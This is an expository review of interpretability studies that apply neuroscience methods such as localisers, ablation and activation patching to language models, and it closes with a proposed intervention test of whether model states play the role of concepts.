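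If damage to one part of the brain impairs arithmetic but not reading, that part may be specialised for arithmetic, or arithmetic may be harder than reading, so that any damage affects it first. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation if damage somewhere else impairs reading but not arithmetic. Psychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

Brain areas with the same function don't lie in exactly the same place in everyone, so neuroscientists often find them in each person with a short standard experiment called a functional localiser. The localiser for the language network compares the brain's responses to sentences with its responses to made-up words.

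Models are much easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can run a model on the same sentence twice, changing only one internal state, so any difference in the output must come from that change. A stroke patient has no undamaged copy of their brain for comparison, and the brain adapts after an injury. A stroke also damages whatever tissue is in the affected area, whereas a researcher can ablate any combination of units in a model and restore them afterwards.

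### Language units and other specialised units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the language localiser to 18 models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, then selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

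They ablated these units in ten of the models. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral 7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence correctly after losing the same number of random units. Ablating 0.125% of the units noticeably lowered scores on three language tests (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units).

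Two other localisers worked less well. One compares hard with easy arithmetic to find the multiple demand network, which is active during many difficult tasks. The other compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find brain areas involved in thinking about other minds. Only three models showed specialised units for reasoning, and only four for social inference.

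In people, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic, reasoning and the understanding of other people's beliefs largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that models don't show this separation, because a model that can't understand text can't do any task presented as text. However, Martin Schrimpf, one of the paper's senior authors, later said in an article by Peterse (2025) for the Swiss university EPFL that the damaged model "could probably still work well on everything else", though he noted that the team hadn't tested this.

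In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined the question in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward networks. They then replaced those neurons' values while the model worked on each of the other tasks.

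| Neurons important for | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on other kinds of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation, because each group of neurons mattered most for its own kind of task. GPT-2, which was no better than chance at the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This makes it less likely that the groups reflect only differences in vocabulary between, say, physical and social problems.

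Language neurons also had little effect on other tasks when Han and colleagues set them to zero or to their average, so the method of swapping values probably doesn't explain the result. Swapping alone would be weaker evidence, because the two versions of a sum have the same grammar and a neuron that deals with grammar should have nearly the same value in both. A better explanation for the conflict with AlKhamissi's view is that the two teams removed different things. Han's language tasks mostly tested points of grammar, such as "the keys are" rather than "the keys is", and the damaged models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned well. AlKhamissi's localiser picked units that distinguish sentences from nonsense, and a model probably needs those for almost any text.

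The comparison with the brain is less direct than it appears in the table, because no one has scanned people's brains during many of the 46 tasks. The researchers assigned tasks to brain networks according to what those networks generally do. Nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic or simple equations, so part of the 32% comes from tasks that closely resemble each other. Still, tasks as different as arithmetic and computer code shared more of their important neurons than tasks from different domains did.

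### Shared structure in questions and clefts

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The same relation occurs in "It was the boy that the man liked" (a cleft) and "Actually, the boy, the man liked" (topicalisation). Most theories of grammar treat these constructions as related. A model could produce all of them correctly with a separate mechanism for each, so its sentences alone don't show whether it uses a shared one.

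Boguraev and colleagues studied seven such constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They learned a direction from six constructions and used it to change the model's states in the seventh. This should fail if the model handles each construction separately. They also tried the directions on two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other used verbs like "ran" and "liked", which lead to the same choice between a full stop and "him" without a filler.

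At every position in the single-clause sentences, the directions worked on new constructions, and did so significantly better than on either control. The models therefore use partly the same mechanism for different constructions. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work on rarer ones, but those learned from other constructions had little effect on topicalisation, which is rare. Directions learned from relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), the most common construction, also had little effect on the others.

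Some results don't fit a neat grammatical rule. The effect was stronger when the fillers in the two sentences were both people or both things, a distinction the usual grammatical account doesn't include. Mechanisms from one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to parts of two-clause sentences. Boguraev and colleagues point out that human grammar may be equally fuzzy. All their sentences came from English templates, so the mechanism may be less uniform in ordinary text.

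### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

The sentence opening "After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. Usually "the bill" is what the politician signed, and a comma follows. But "the bill" can also be the subject of the next clause, followed by "was". Readers who expect the comma slow down when they reach "was". Psychologists have long argued about whether people consider one interpretation at a time or several.

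Hanna and Mueller examined this in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. For sentences like the one about the politician, they found 65 features in Pythia that strongly affected the choice between a comma and "was". Most of those in the early layers detected a single word, such as "the". Some of those in later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

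They then set the subject features at "bill" to a high value and the object features to zero, and adjusted the end-of-clause features to match. Before the change, Pythia gave the comma a higher probability than "was". Afterwards, it gave "was" the higher probability. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. In the unaltered model, more than half of the features for each reading were active at once, so Pythia seems to represent both readings, not just the more likely one.

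The 65 features are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller measured how well the selected features reproduce the full model's preference, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The 65 features scored 3.48, perhaps because they leave out features that push the other way. A set of 155 features for another type of sentence scored only 0.20, and a good match would take many hundreds of features.

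Their last experiment bears most directly on conceptual roles. They gave Gemma completed sentences and asked questions about what they meant, which it answered correctly 71% to 83% of the time. If Gemma had worked out the subject and object of a sentence, it should have been able to use that information to answer. But the features behind its answers hardly overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions (0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other), and changing the subject and object features barely affected the answers. Some of the features that did influence the answers just promoted "Yes" and were active on phrases like "Of course". Information about subjects and objects therefore affected Gemma's next-word predictions but had little influence on its answers, whereas in people one would expect it to influence both.

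### Inheriting properties

If you learn that dogs have a certain hormone, you will probably infer that corgis have it too. You may infer this because you know corgis are dogs, or because corgis seem similar to dogs. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found evidence that similarity matters. People were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

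Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The word "daxable" is made up, so the models can't have memorised the answer. Across 4,032 pairs, the models gave the answer that fits the categories 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the pairs. But they were also more inclined to say yes when the two things were similar, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure based on human judgments.

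To find the cause, the researchers patched part of the model's internal state from one question into another. The correct answer is yes for toys and dolls, because dolls are toys, and no for fruit and puppies. If the patched part represents "the second thing is a kind of the first", moving it from the toy question to the fruit question should change the model's answer from no to yes. Patching was most effective around the last token of the second noun, in roughly the middle layers.

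In all four models, patching produced the expected answer 80% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for a patch with no effect. The success rate fell to between 63% and 67% when category and similarity conflicted, as with bees, which resemble birds but aren't birds. When similarity was measured by word use instead, the rate fell by only three to five percentage points.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of category and similarity are entangled. Because their method learns which part of a state to patch, it might have been flexible enough to find an effect anywhere. To check this, they trained it to make the model favour the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no, and the method always did worse on this task. But the expected answers were based on the true categories rather than the model's own answers, so a model that wrongly treats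 bees as birds would lower the score even if the patch transferred its judgment perfectly.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing conceptual role, because the researchers changed a relation between two concepts and measured an inference that depends on it. It also gives some support to research on similarity, since similarity seems to influence what the models infer.

### NeuroCogMap

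In July 2026, Sun, Lu and colleagues tried to map a whole model at once in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into 270 "parcels", a term neuroscientists use for areas of the brain. They gave the parcels names such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and linked them to broader abilities.

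Some of their evidence is causal. Suppressing the parcels they had linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. However, they had used the effects of interventions, among other things, to link parcels to abilities, so this result is partly to be expected. Steering had a larger effect. Adjusting the relevant parcels raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%.

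This evidence doesn't fully support the names of the parcels. The steering result shows that the chosen parcels together affect refusal, but not that any of them evaluates laws or morals. Parcels that simply made the words of a refusal more likely would have the same effect. A model that refused every request would also score 100% on a set of harmful requests.

Much of the other research is correlational. Sun and colleagues describe some false answers as a failure of "higher-order evaluative control", because parcels with names like "Binary Fact-Check" were less active during those answers than during true ones. The parcels also predicted brain activity in people listening to stories slightly better than ordinary features of language models (a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.37). Neither result shows that the parcels perform the functions they are named after.

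### What interventions can miss

Researchers usually choose which internal states to change using correlational methods, the same methods that interventions are meant to improve on. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this can leave important states untested. Their small network computes an easy feature and a hard one. A researcher who looked for the directions of greatest variance would find the easy feature, confirm by intervention that it affects the output, and never test the hard one.

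How reliably units respond can also be a poor guide to how much they matter. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a localiser to find the units most responsive to each of 67 points of English grammar in seven models. When they repeated the search with different sentences, 63% to 95% of the units were the same. Ablating these units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for random units, but the drop was 20.9% in one model and only 0.8% in another. Accuracy didn't fall more for the points of grammar with the most consistent units.

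A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose a model answers yes when the sum of two internal values, A and B, is greater than 1, and each normally lies between 0 and 1. They matter equally, but if a researcher sets A to 10, the answer is yes whatever B is, so B seems irrelevant. Ablation can instead hide the importance of the mechanism it removes. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, so each looks unimportant when tested alone.

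Setting A to 10 also puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Patching can do this too, even though it uses states from real sentences. In the example with "who" and "that", the patched state at "man" comes from a sentence with "who", while the other states come from one with "that". No ordinary sentence produces this combination, so the model never encountered it in training. The output may show how the model reacts to an unusual mixture of states rather than how it normally works. Random changes of the same size are a useful check, because they show how much disruption alone changes the output.

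### A test of conceptual role

A researcher could test whether a state has the role of a particular concept by changing the state and checking whether the inferences that depend on the concept change and others do not. None of these studies did this for an everyday concept, but their methods would allow it.

Suppose a model reads "Anna bought a candle", and a researcher patches in the state for "stamp" from "Anna bought a stamp". If the patched state has the role of the concept of a stamp, the answers to some questions should change:

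| Question | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Does Anna now have what she needs to post her letter? | Changes from no to yes |
| Could she use it to light a dark room? | Changes from yes to no |
| Does she have less money than before? | Stays yes |
| Did Anna buy it? | Stays yes |

Patching the whole state before the first layer would make this test too easy, because it would amount to changing the word. A better version would learn a single direction from the question about posting a letter, as Boguraev's team did with six constructions, and then try it on other questions, such as whether the thing belongs on an envelope. If those answers changed too, the model would have something that works as one concept. If only the answer about posting changed, the direction would control just that answer, which Hanna and Mueller's results suggest could easily happen.

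Wherever possible, researchers should use data from people to predict what an intervention on a model will do. Psychologists can't directly change a person's concept of a stamp, but they can ask people to suppose that stamps are free and record how their answers to other questions change. Researchers could then weaken the connection between stamps and payment inside a model and see whether the same answers change by similar amounts.

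A graded comparison would also make two of the older objections easier to answer. If Fodor and Lepore are right that a change to one concept spreads to others, unrelated answers may not stay exactly the same, but they should change much less than related ones. Quine doubted that anyone could separate the inferences that belong to a meaning from mere beliefs. The test doesn't require a sharp division between them, because it measures how strongly each inference depends on the state.

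The test wouldn't settle what a word refers to. Putnam's two speakers would give identical results, although one is talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.
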